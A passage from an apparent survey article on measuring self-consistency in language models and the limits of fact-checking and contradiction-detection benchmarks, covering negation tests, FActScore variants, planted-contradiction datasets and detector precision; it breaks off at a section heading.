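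Nested negation was the hardest category for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which answered consistently in only 50% of question families. One question puts three negations in front of the claim that cats are mammals, so the right answer is "no". With high reasoning effort, consistency in this category rose to 94%, but in the category on "all" and "some" it fell from 92% to 20%. The model had begun to answer "Cannot be determined" to questions that did have an answer, and did so on 119 of 250 questions.

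These abstentions show a weakness in the measure. If a model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions, its answers would be consistent, but the family would count as inconsistent. "Family consistency" is a strict form of accuracy, like the "perfectly consistent" groups in ConCoRD. But GPT-5.4's 119 errors fell in 40 families, an average of three in each, so it often did give conflicting answers.

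Models can also contradict themselves when an open question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, in a separate prompt, "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" both times, in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

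### Reading consistency from token probabilities

A tester can also apply these rules to the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, before it writes an answer. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) do this with a set of tests called PROBCT in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. For negation, they compare the probability of "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" with its probability after "A golden retriever is not a". Many words can sensibly follow either phrase, so even good answers have low raw probabilities. The researchers convert each probability into an estimate of how likely the model is to treat the word as an acceptable continuation.

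They then calculate the probability that the answers obey the rule and compare it with the probability when every statement is given 0.5. Suppose "dog" gets 0.8 after "is a" and 0.7 after "is not a". The rule requires exactly one of the two to be acceptable, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. This is below the baseline of 0.5, so the example fails.

Twelve models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters beat the baseline on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples. The models had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions, so the results don't carry over directly to chat assistants. The scores also don't distinguish between accepting a word in both contexts and accepting it in neither. A model that prefers "breed" to "dog" in both sentences would fail the test without contradicting itself.

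Larger models often did worse on transitivity and implication. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of examples above the baseline fell from 81.0% for the smallest model to 40.4% for the largest on transitivity, and from 79.7% to 45.2% on implication. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason less well. An implication fails only when its condition holds and its consequence doesn't, so a model that gives low probabilities to everything will pass. The larger Gemma models also gave more probability to specific statements ("is a dog") than to the broader ones that follow from them ("is a mammal"). That may reflect how people write, since few would describe a golden retriever as a mammal.

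### Asking a model to check its own work

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) links two prompts by asking a model to produce something with a required property, then asking the same model to judge whether the result has that property. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. If it chooses another option, its two responses disagree, and the tester can see this without knowing the subject.

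They ran 12 such tests on ten models, with 491 concepts and 3,951 test cases in total. Some tests have more possible answers than others, so they correct for chance:

score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model agrees with itself 70% of the time on a yes-or-no test, its score is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.4. Average scores ranged from 0.91, for listing attributes a concept lacks, to −0.08, for giving a right answer with a deliberately incomplete reason.

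A low score doesn't always indicate a contradiction. If a model is asked for an incomplete explanation but writes a complete one, and then correctly judges it complete, it has failed the task without applying the concept inconsistently. A high score can also be misleading. In tests where "yes" is the consistent response, a model that always answers "yes" will get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from this tendency.

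The researchers also compared the scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher agreement tended to reproduce more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for medical knowledge. But within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Much of the association across models came from the test with incomplete reasons. A comparison of ten models also can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

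### Stances on disputed issues

Some questions, such as whether sweatshops help poor countries, have no agreed answer. A truthfulness benchmark can't score a model's opinion on them, but a tester can check whether the model gives the same opinion each time. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts taken from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why "you believe that" sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other why "you believe that" they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development.

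An LLM judge rates each pair of responses from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). If the model declines to answer both prompts, the pair scores 2, and if it declines only one, the pair scores 0. The average converts to a scale from 0 to 100:

consistency = 100 × (average + 2) / 4

A model that refused every prompt would score 100. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest score, 68.8, but pairs with at least one refusal contributed about 30 of those points. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same, 68.3, with only about 7 points from such pairs. GPT-5-chat almost never refused and scored 19.5.

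The judge seems to use a narrower range of scores than people do. It gave 81.5 to pairs of responses that the researchers had written to agree, while people gave them 99. In the January 2026 version, Gupta and colleagues report scores from about 10% to about 80%, with only Claude models scoring high.

A low score is hard to interpret because the prompts tell the model what it believes and ask for reasons. A model may treat them as requests to argue a side, in which case writing opposing essays wouldn't be a contradiction. The responses could still be counted as inconsistent because each states an opinion in the model's own voice, and a person who sees only one will take it as the model's view. To help tell whether the model is arguing assigned sides or expressing inconsistent views, a tester could add a neutral question such as "Are sweatshops good or bad for workers?" and compare the answer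 with both essays.

### Ten runs of one prompt

All these tests compare answers to different prompts. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt is easier to measure but reveals less about contradictions. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one cybersecurity question to Google's research agent ten times and compared all 45 pairs of reports. They measured overlap by dividing the number of items two reports shared by the number that appeared in either.

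The median overlap was 0.12 for names of organisations, products and the like, and just over 0.01 for web addresses. A typical report contained 162 names and cited 79 addresses, so two typical reports would share about 35 names and one or two addresses. These figures come from one system and one prompt. Among types of name, the overlap was highest for countries and hacking groups, and close to zero for security products.

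Low overlap doesn't show that the reports contradict each other, since two reports can recommend different security products and both be right.

### Different readings of linked questions

The main objection to comparing separate answers is that a mismatch may not be a contradiction. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether the company Norvane grew last year, and "no" when asked in another prompt whether it was bigger at the end of the year than at the start. The first answer could be about revenue and the second about staff. In a single text, the surrounding sentences usually show which measure is meant, but separate prompts have no shared context.

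Testers can reduce this problem by writing precise questions. Paleka and colleagues gave each question a date and detailed criteria for what counts as "yes", and rejected a supposed negation if its criteria didn't match. Yoon and colleagues screened their negated questions for grammar, ambiguity and meaning. Gu and Chen checked theirs by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed.

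A passive-voice version of each base question served as a control for wording. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of families, but it answered both the base question and the contrapositive correctly in only 72.4%. If the model were simply reading separate prompts differently, the passive-voice versions should have caused more errors than they did.

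o1-mini's forecasts failed the negation check on 58% of the groups from forecasting sites, but they also failed the paraphrase check, a control in which only the wording changes, on 56%. The 58% is therefore poor evidence of a specific problem with negation. A tester can measure run-to-run agreement by repeating each prompt several times, then look for mismatches beyond the variation she sees when nothing changes. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging several answers can reduce such random inconsistency.

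Models will still misread some questions, and whether the resulting inconsistencies should count depends on the purpose of the test. A test of a model's outputs should count them, because incompatible answers are a problem for the reader whatever the cause. They are weaker evidence about what the model believes. When GPT-5.4 gets a triple negation about cats wrong, it is more likely to have missed a "not" than to have changed its view of cats, especially since more reasoning removed most of the failures in that category.

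## Can every claim pass and the whole still fail?

Testers compare a model's answers to related questions when they have no answer key. With a perfect key, they could skip the comparison, because every contradiction includes at least one false claim, and they would find it by checking each claim against the key.

However, the argument requires a checker that considers every claim in the text, including claims about how events are connected, reads each one as it is meant in the text, and judges without error whether it is true. Real checkers fall short at each of these steps. Some of the errors they miss are contradictions that a consistency test could catch, but others leave a text that is false and still consistent.

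### Claims that no source settles

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from 11 models' answers to 85 questions, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The questions came from misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators looked for evidence on pages from a fixed list of accountable websites. They found support for 48.6% of the claims and refuted 13.1%. They found no decisive evidence for 29.2%, and the remaining 9.1%, such as opinions, could not be true or false.

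38% of the claims had no verdict, even though the questions were about the real world. This was rarely for lack of pages to read, since the annotators had more than nine candidate pages per claim on average. But they could use only approved sites and no PDFs, so a wider search would probably have settled some of these claims.

The share is likely to be higher for fiction, forecasts and plans. Suppose a model drafts a business plan in which an office in Leeds opens in March, but later writes that the company will have no office there until June. Nobody can look up either claim, but they can't both come true. FActScore would count both as unsupported, along with every other claim about the future, so the plan would score no worse than one without the contradiction.

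Some checkers discard such claims before checking begins. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model skip any sentence that contains no verifiable claim or whose ambiguity the context can't resolve. *DecMetrics* (2025) suggests that checkers can disregard unverifiable claims, such as the claim that a plant pigment "is like a superhero cape". Ignoring that comparison loses little, but a checker that ignores both statements about the Leeds office can't detect that they conflict.

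### Two claims at 80%

Even when evidence exists, a checker can accept a plausible falsehood. Niwa and colleagues had six models label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They scored the models by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Given only the claim, the models scored between 0.444 and 0.600, compared with about 0.31 for random guessing. Given the exact passage that the annotators had relied on, they scored between 0.691 and 0.770, which is still far from perfect. In practice, a checker has to find that passage first.

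The errors were also more common in the claims that mattered most. When the models read a longer extract from the right page, all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, was correct on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims.

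A contradiction can expose an error that looks plausible on its own. If claims A and B cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities, so

P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1

The probabilities of two contradictory claims can't add up to more than 100%. If a checker gives each claim 80%, the total is 160%, so at least one estimate must be 30 points or more too high. The tester can work this out without knowing which claim is false.

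A checker that estimates each probability separately can exceed this limit. In the simplest version of FactReasoner, Marinescu and colleagues connect each claim only to the passages retrieved for it. If one website supports A and another supports B, this version can rate both claims as probable.

The limit is looser for larger conflicts. When *k* claims cannot all be true, at least one is always false, so their probabilities can add up to at most *k* − 1. The three conflicting claims in the Norvane profile can total 2, so each could be about 67% likely. A checker that accepts every claim above 50% could then pass all three, even if its probabilities were exactly right for the evidence it had. With five claims, each could be 80% likely. A consistency test is therefore redundant only if the checker can identify which claims are true, and good probabilities are not enough for that.

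### Conflicts that the score doesn't show

Even a checker with that knowledge can only judge claims that a model has already made. If a benchmark tests only Hallam's birth year, a model that answers correctly gets full marks, even if another prompt would lead it to give an age at the founding that contradicts that year.

When both claims do appear, an average can make the contradiction look minor. An answer with 20 claims, one of which contradicts another, can still have a factual precision of 95%. The average also doesn't distinguish between errors that conflict with the rest of the answer and errors that fit it. If two answers of 20 claims each contain two false ones, both score 90%, even though one may have an invented birthplace and degree that nobody could spot without looking them up, while the other has dates that a careful reader would see are impossible.

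Contradictions can also show that a precision score is wrong. If a text of *n* claims has *m* contradictions that share no claims, at least *m* of the claims are false, so

factual precision ≤ 1 − *m*/*n*

A report with 40 claims and six separate contradictions can have at most 34 true claims, or 85%. If the contradictions are real, a fact-checker that gives the report 95% has made mistakes.

### One biography, two men

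Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had Llama 2 13B Chat write a biography of Dick Hanley, and it gave the swimmer's date of birth and the other man's date of death. A reader would conclude that a swimmer had died in his thirties. But Wikipedia supports every claim on one page or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

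The checker in effect matched the name to different people in different claims. The biography describes a single man, and the date of death is false for him. But when that claim is checked alone, a page about someone else with the same name appears to confirm it, as with Ann Jansson's medal.

To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names taken at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each name belongs to 4.6 Wikipedia entries on average. For each name, the models received five short Wikipedia passages and had to write a biography from them. The page titles often included labels such as "(Swimmer)", which would have helped the models tell the people apart.

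Their revised metric, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. Split the biography into atomic claims, as FActScore does.
2. Group together claims that a reader with no outside knowledge might take to be about the same person.
3. Match each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best.
4. Check each claim against its own group's page and no other.

The formula changes accordingly:

D-FActScore = claims supported by their own group's page / all claims

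Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley contains ten claims, six true only of the swimmer and four true only of the other Dick Hanley. FActScore gives it 100%. If the text seems to describe one man, D-FActScore puts all ten claims in one group and matches it to the swimmer's page, which supports six of them, so the score is 60%. If the text makes clear that it describes two men, D-FActScore puts the claims in two groups and all ten pass. In a real example, a biography of John Hemming combined details of three people and scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

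Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models on both metrics:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The score fell by about 16 points for Llama and 9 for Tulu, which reversed their ranking. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which helps its FActScore, while Tulu was better at telling people apart. ChatGPT usually described each person separately. The models date from 2023, and AmbigBio contains only ambiguous names, so the drops don't show how often current models merge people in ordinary use.

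Chiang and Lee also automated the metric, using GPT-3.5 to form the groups and ChatGPT to check the claims. This version ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did but gave Llama 86.4, eight points higher than their score. It showed only about half the drop from FActScore.

A consistency test might not have caught the error, since a man can be born in 1936 and die in 1970. A biography that merges two people contradicts itself only if details of their lives conflict, such as when it gives two birth dates or says someone coached a team before he was born. D-FActScore finds the error because it checks the claims against external facts, but this requires first working out which claims belong together.

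### True events in a false order

Splitting can remove other context besides names, such as causal links. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that D-FActScore would not catch the error in a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first.

A writer can suggest a false cause by putting true events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A summary that puts the outing first suggests that Amy provoked the violence, even though each event did happen.

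MontageLie, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, contains 1,303 instances based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each truthful summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. The researchers also had the model paraphrase the truthful summaries with techniques such as flashbacks, which change the order of telling but keep the meaning.

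The difficulty of an instance depends on how thoroughly the program shuffled the events:

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a shuffle degree of 0.1, and reversing the whole list gives 1. The four levels are easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). Lies with less shuffling are harder to detect because they stay closer to the truth.

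An evaluator scores how well each summary agrees with the original book or script. The benchmark then measures how well the scores separate honest summaries from lies, using AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen honest summary scores higher than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. An evaluator that guesses gets 50. The results include DoveScore, the researchers' own method:

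| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance, as one would expect, because the accurate and false summaries contain the same events. GPT-4o-mini, which read each summary whole, scored highest among the existing evaluators, at 64.23. The other language models tested were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

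MontageLie measures whether a text departs from its source, and its lies don't contradict themselves. People who checked a sample judged at least 94% of the lies at each level to be coherent. A test of internal consistency should therefore pass most of them, even though the events didn't happen in the order they give.

The benchmark does not refute the logic of checking claims one by one, either. A summary that puts the outing before the violence makes a false claim about their order. The checker's list omits that claim because the splitter extracted the two events but not the link between them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also cites the argument that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the text states.

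DoveScore restores one of the missing links. It separates events from descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts, and checks each against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions that it supports, and O is 1 minus the shuffle degree. Suppose a summary contains eight events and four descriptions, all of them supported. It would score 1 without the order check, but if half the pairs of events are in the wrong order, it scores 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3, or about 0.67.

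With the same language model, DoveScore's average was almost 15 points above FActScore's but only one point above that of GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary. On extreme cases, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. The formula helps to explain this, because it penalises the number of pairs in the wrong order regardless of how much harm each error does. The eight events in the example form 28 pairs, and a summary with only one pair in the wrong order still scores 0.98, even if that error reverses who is to blame.

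### Putting the context back

Gunjal and Durrett add a short identifying detail to claims that have lost their context, and they tested this remedy on 726 claims from AmbigBio biographies. With plain atomic claims, a checker rejected only 22.4% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported. With the added detail, it rejected 38.8%. Based on the accuracy figures, only about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, so the improvement amounts to roughly 19 claims.

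Replacing a pronoun with a name isn't enough for fact-checking. *DecMetrics* questions whether changing "he" to "Lanny Flaherty" helps much, and the change doesn't help at all when the name is ambiguous, as with Dick Hanley. Other facts span several sentences. *VeriFact* (2025) uses several language models to find facts that are incomplete or missing from the extracted list, then rewrites them to restore the context and relations they need.

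TriQua, a method from 2026, stores the context separately from the main fact. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example of a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. A splitter that produces only triples puts the date and the exclusion in triples of their own, which leaves "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim without either condition. TriQua keeps that triple but attaches the date and the exclusion to it as "qualifiers". The checker judges them together but can mark a single part as wrong:

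TriQuaScore = supported triples and qualifiers / all triples and qualifiers

If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3. A method that treats it as a single claim would give it 0.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore, which keeps such conditions inside ordinary sentences, on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, varying slightly with the language model it used. That error was 4% to 10% smaller than VeriScore's, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

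These figures are weak evidence of how well a metric handles merged biographies. The human scores are the share of atomic claims that Wikipedia supports, so a metric can match them perfectly and still give the Dick Hanley biography 100%. Liu and colleagues also tested whether TriQua's extracted facts could stand alone, but they did not penalise ambiguity already in the original text, so a bare "Dick Hanley" would pass. Qualifiers can record causes and sequences, so TriQua might catch the false "because" in the sentence about Mount Fuji. It is less clear whether TriQua would record an order that a summary only implies. The main experiments include neither AmbigBio nor MontageLie.

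When the evidence was already at hand, models judged short claims more accurately without splitting them. On ClearFacts, a collection of such claims, a large Qwen model scored 86.2 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 with TriQua. A smaller Qwen model scored 87.6 and 83.5. Splitting may help more when a checker has to search the web for evidence, which this comparison doesn't cover.

A checker can also judge one claim at a time with the whole answer in view. Niwa and colleagues tried this, instructing models to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. All four open models became much less accurate. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw each claim with the deciding passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and the full answer. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370. Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models treat the surrounding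 answer as evidence for the claim. Macro-F1 fell much less for the two commercial models, from 0.776 to 0.714 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.761 to 0.750 for Claude Sonnet 5.

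## Can the detectors of contradictions be trusted?

Consistency tests depend on detectors that make mistakes, much like the fact-checking models that Niwa and colleagues tested. An NLI model, an LLM judge or a person can miss a real contradiction or report one that isn't there. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

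### Why false alarms can outnumber real finds

Most pairs of claims in a text are compatible, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a text yields 1,000 pairs of claims, one of which is contradictory, and a detector catches 90% of contradictory pairs and wrongly flags 1% of compatible ones. On average, it will find 0.9 contradictions and raise 9.99 false alarms (999 × 0.01), or about 11 false alarms for each contradiction it finds.

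In general, if a share π of all pairs conflict, and the detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

For the same detector, this gives:

| Contradictory pairs per 1,000 | Real finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 98.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.99 | 8.3% |

A developer who tests the detector on a collection where half the pairs conflict will therefore measure a precision of 98.9%, but in a text with one conflict per 1,000 pairs, 11 out of 12 conflicts the detector reports would be false. The ConStory checker's precision of 88% was likewise measured on stories with an average of five planted errors each, and would probably be lower for stories with fewer.

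False alarms also penalise longer texts. A consistent text with 45 claims has 990 pairs, so this detector would raise about ten false alarms. A consistent text with 90 claims has 4,005 pairs and would get about 40, which is twice as many per claim.

A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share of contradictory pairs = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, the detector flags 1.089% of pairs, and the formula correctly gives a true share of 0.1%. But when conflicts are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the real false-alarm rate were 1.05% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply a true share of only 0.04%.

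Checking every flagged pair again with a second detector helps more. If the second detector keeps 90% of the real contradictions and 5% of the false alarms, precision rises from 8% to 62%. This works only if the second detector doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful when both run on the same model.

### Documents with one planted contradiction

Measuring recall requires knowing where the contradictions are, so testers usually plant them. *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) introduced ContraDoc, which contains 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. The documents are news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of up to 2,200 tokens (roughly 1,600 words).

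GPT-4 picked statements from each document and wrote a contradictory version of each. A program then inserted the new statement or put it in place of the original, and kept the result only if the text still read fluently by two automatic measures. Finally, two people saw the relevant passages highlighted and had to confirm the contradiction. They also labelled its type, and a contradiction could have more than one:

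| Type | Original | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A woman donated her kidney | She never donated it |
| Number | All donors are aged 20 to 45 | One donor is 70 |
| Content | She donated it to a stranger | She donated it to a close friend |
| Opinion | A doctor praises a project | The doctor dislikes it |
| Emotion | A rescue team searches worriedly | The team searches happily |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married | Jane is Tom's sister |
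| Fact | A road is in New York | The road is in California |
| Cause | Someone slams a door | The door then opens |

Some of these are not strict contradictions, since a slammed door can bounce open. In 155 documents, the two conflicting statements are more than four sentences apart.

Li, Raheja and Kumar tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 detect contradictions. GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable. The models were much better at detecting contradictions about facts than about emotions or perspectives.

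*Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used ContraDoc to test whether a detector gives the same verdict when run again. It found that asking Llama and Qwen models to reason step by step improved detection but reduced agreement between runs. The reasoning tended to cover only some of the relevant sentences, and different ones each time. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refer to more of the document raised its accuracy from 38.5% to 51.1% and its agreement between runs from 59.6% to 76.2%. The accuracy figures are probably for a task that also requires locating the contradiction, because always answering "yes" would be right about half the time if only the verdict counted.

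The agreement measure compares two runs on each document and counts a match if both are right or both are wrong. A detector that makes the same mistakes each time can therefore have high agreement.

### Right verdict, wrong sentence

A detector can correctly call a document contradictory for the wrong reason. Suppose it finds the planted contradiction in half the contradictory documents, and reports a nonexistent conflict in 30% of all documents, whether or not they contain a real one. Out of 100 contradictory documents, it will call 65 contradictory, but in 15 of those it will have reported only a nonexistent conflict.

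Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore score the sentences that a detector gives as evidence. Their three measures are:

- **Evidence hit:** 1 if the detector returns every conflicting sentence, otherwise 0.
- **Evidence precision:** the share of returned sentences that belong to the conflict.
- **Evidence recall:** the share of conflicting sentences that the detector returns.

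The same measures work for atomic claims. On the Norvane profile, with its three conflicting claims, a detector could score as follows:

| Claims returned | Hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conflicting claims | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birth year only | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Birth year and headcount | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| All nine claims | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

One measure isn't enough to judge a detector, because it can get a perfect hit score by flagging the whole text and perfect precision by flagging only one obviously contradictory claim.

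A detector's hit rate over all contradictory documents is the share of them it flags multiplied by its hit rate on the flagged ones. If it flags 80% and gives complete evidence for 75% of those, its overall hit rate is 60%.

Tan and colleagues used these measures to test a method that removes the sentences a model has returned and asks it to look again, repeating this until the model finds nothing more. A final prompt asks the model to discard weak evidence. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this method generally gave the best evidence, but no method was clearly best at the yes-or-no verdict, so a benchmark that recorded only verdicts would not have shown the improvement.

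Tan and colleagues score evidence automatically, counting a returned sentence as correct if its wording is similar enough to the labelled one. A planted sentence may differ from the original by only a word or a number, so if both remain in the document, a detector that quotes one could get credit for finding the other.

Evidence can also guide training. Chen, Lyu and colleagues give their model up to 2 points for correctly reporting a contradiction and citing the right sentences, but deduct a point if it cites the wrong ones. Missing a contradiction earns 0, so the model scores better by overlooking one than by reporting one and citing the wrong sentences.

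When a conflict involves more than two texts, a detector has to find every text involved. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) includes "conditional" contradictions, in which two documents conflict only when a third is taken into account. In one of its tasks, the model is told the type of conflict and must list the documents responsible, which tests whether it can locate a conflict separately from whether it can detect one.

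### Planted and natural contradictions

High recall on planted contradictions is useful only if they resemble the ones writers and models produce by accident. *LegalWiz* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks often use plain, generic sentences, whereas real legal documents are formal and complex. It proposes generating legal-style documents with conflicts such as reversed obligations and mismatched dates, and having people check that these are realistic.

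In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested automatic reviewers on 257 papers from AI conferences. They planted 1,164 contradictions, each in its own copy of a paper, and checked whether the reviews mentioned them. They chose which passages to alter by using a language model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depend on each other. They treated a contradiction as more serious the closer it was to a main claim on this map.

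The researchers' own system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of its lead came from using a Claude model, while the others used GPT models. All systems generally did worse on contradictions further from the main claims. The benchmark measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize a review for listing problems that don't exist.

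People then rated 50 of the planted contradictions and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewing system could notice such a passage because it is awkward rather than because it contains a contradiction. Teo and colleagues point out that this should make the benchmark easier than real reviewing.

They also tested the systems on papers that had been withdrawn because of real errors, with the authors' comments explaining why. All four systems did worse than on the planted contradictions:

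| System | Similar problem found | Exact match with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| AgentReview | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 5.2% | 2.4% |

The drop isn't a clean measure of the difference between planted and natural contradictions. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems are designed for machine learning papers. A false lemma also doesn't have to contradict anything else in the paper. A fairer test would compare planted and natural contradictions in the same papers.

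The judge that decided whether a review mentioned the planted contradiction almost never gave credit wrongly, but it recognised only 86.8% of correct detections. If that rate held throughout, a measured detection rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%.

### Subtle flaws in conversations

*RankJudge* makes planted flaws harder to recognise by forbidding obvious ones. Each test item consists of two conversations about the same source document, one of which has a flaw in a single turn. There are seven types of flaw, including self-contradiction, evasion and unnecessary refusal. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With five turns, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of success.

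A human audit of 120 pairs found 17 with ambiguous or wrong labels, mostly among the hardest pairs. The final benchmark excludes these 17, the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, and any pair on which all 21 judges gave the same verdict. These exclusions make sense for ranking judges, since a pair on which all judges agree can't separate them. But they make the benchmark unsuitable for estimating recall, because they remove any contradiction that every judge missed.

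Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, 92 rating points ahead of GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of judging a pair correctly, Gemini has about a 63% chance. The weakest judges labelled far too many flaws as evasion. Because the ratings combine all seven types of flaw, a highly ranked judge isn't necessarily good at detecting contradictions.

### Conflicting figures in legal files

In all these tests, the detector receives the text it has to check, but an agent working through a folder of documents first has to find the conflicting passages. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files for 11 legal due-diligence tasks by changing a recurring figure in some documents but not others. The agents had to write a report on warning signs in the files, and their instructions didn't mention the conflicts.

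Three models did each task twice. When a single agent worked alone, it retrieved both conflicting figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each flagged the conflict in 15.8% of cases when working alone. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved both figures in 69.9% of cases but overlooked most of the conflicts. Haiku retrieved both in only 21.2% of cases and flagged the conflict in roughly three-quarters of those.

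Dividing the files among several agents improved retrieval but not detection. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, the workers together retrieved both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the final report flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts. The workers reported both figures to the lead for only about a third of the pairs they had retrieved, since a figure looks unremarkable to a worker who hasn't seen the other one. Detection was highest, at 24.2%, when the lead could read the files itself and choose whether to delegate.

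An LLM judge decided whether each report flagged the planted conflict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked by hand and found three passes that the judge had given for a neighbouring comparison rather than the planted conflict, another case of a correct verdict based on the wrong evidence.

### Agreement between judges and with people

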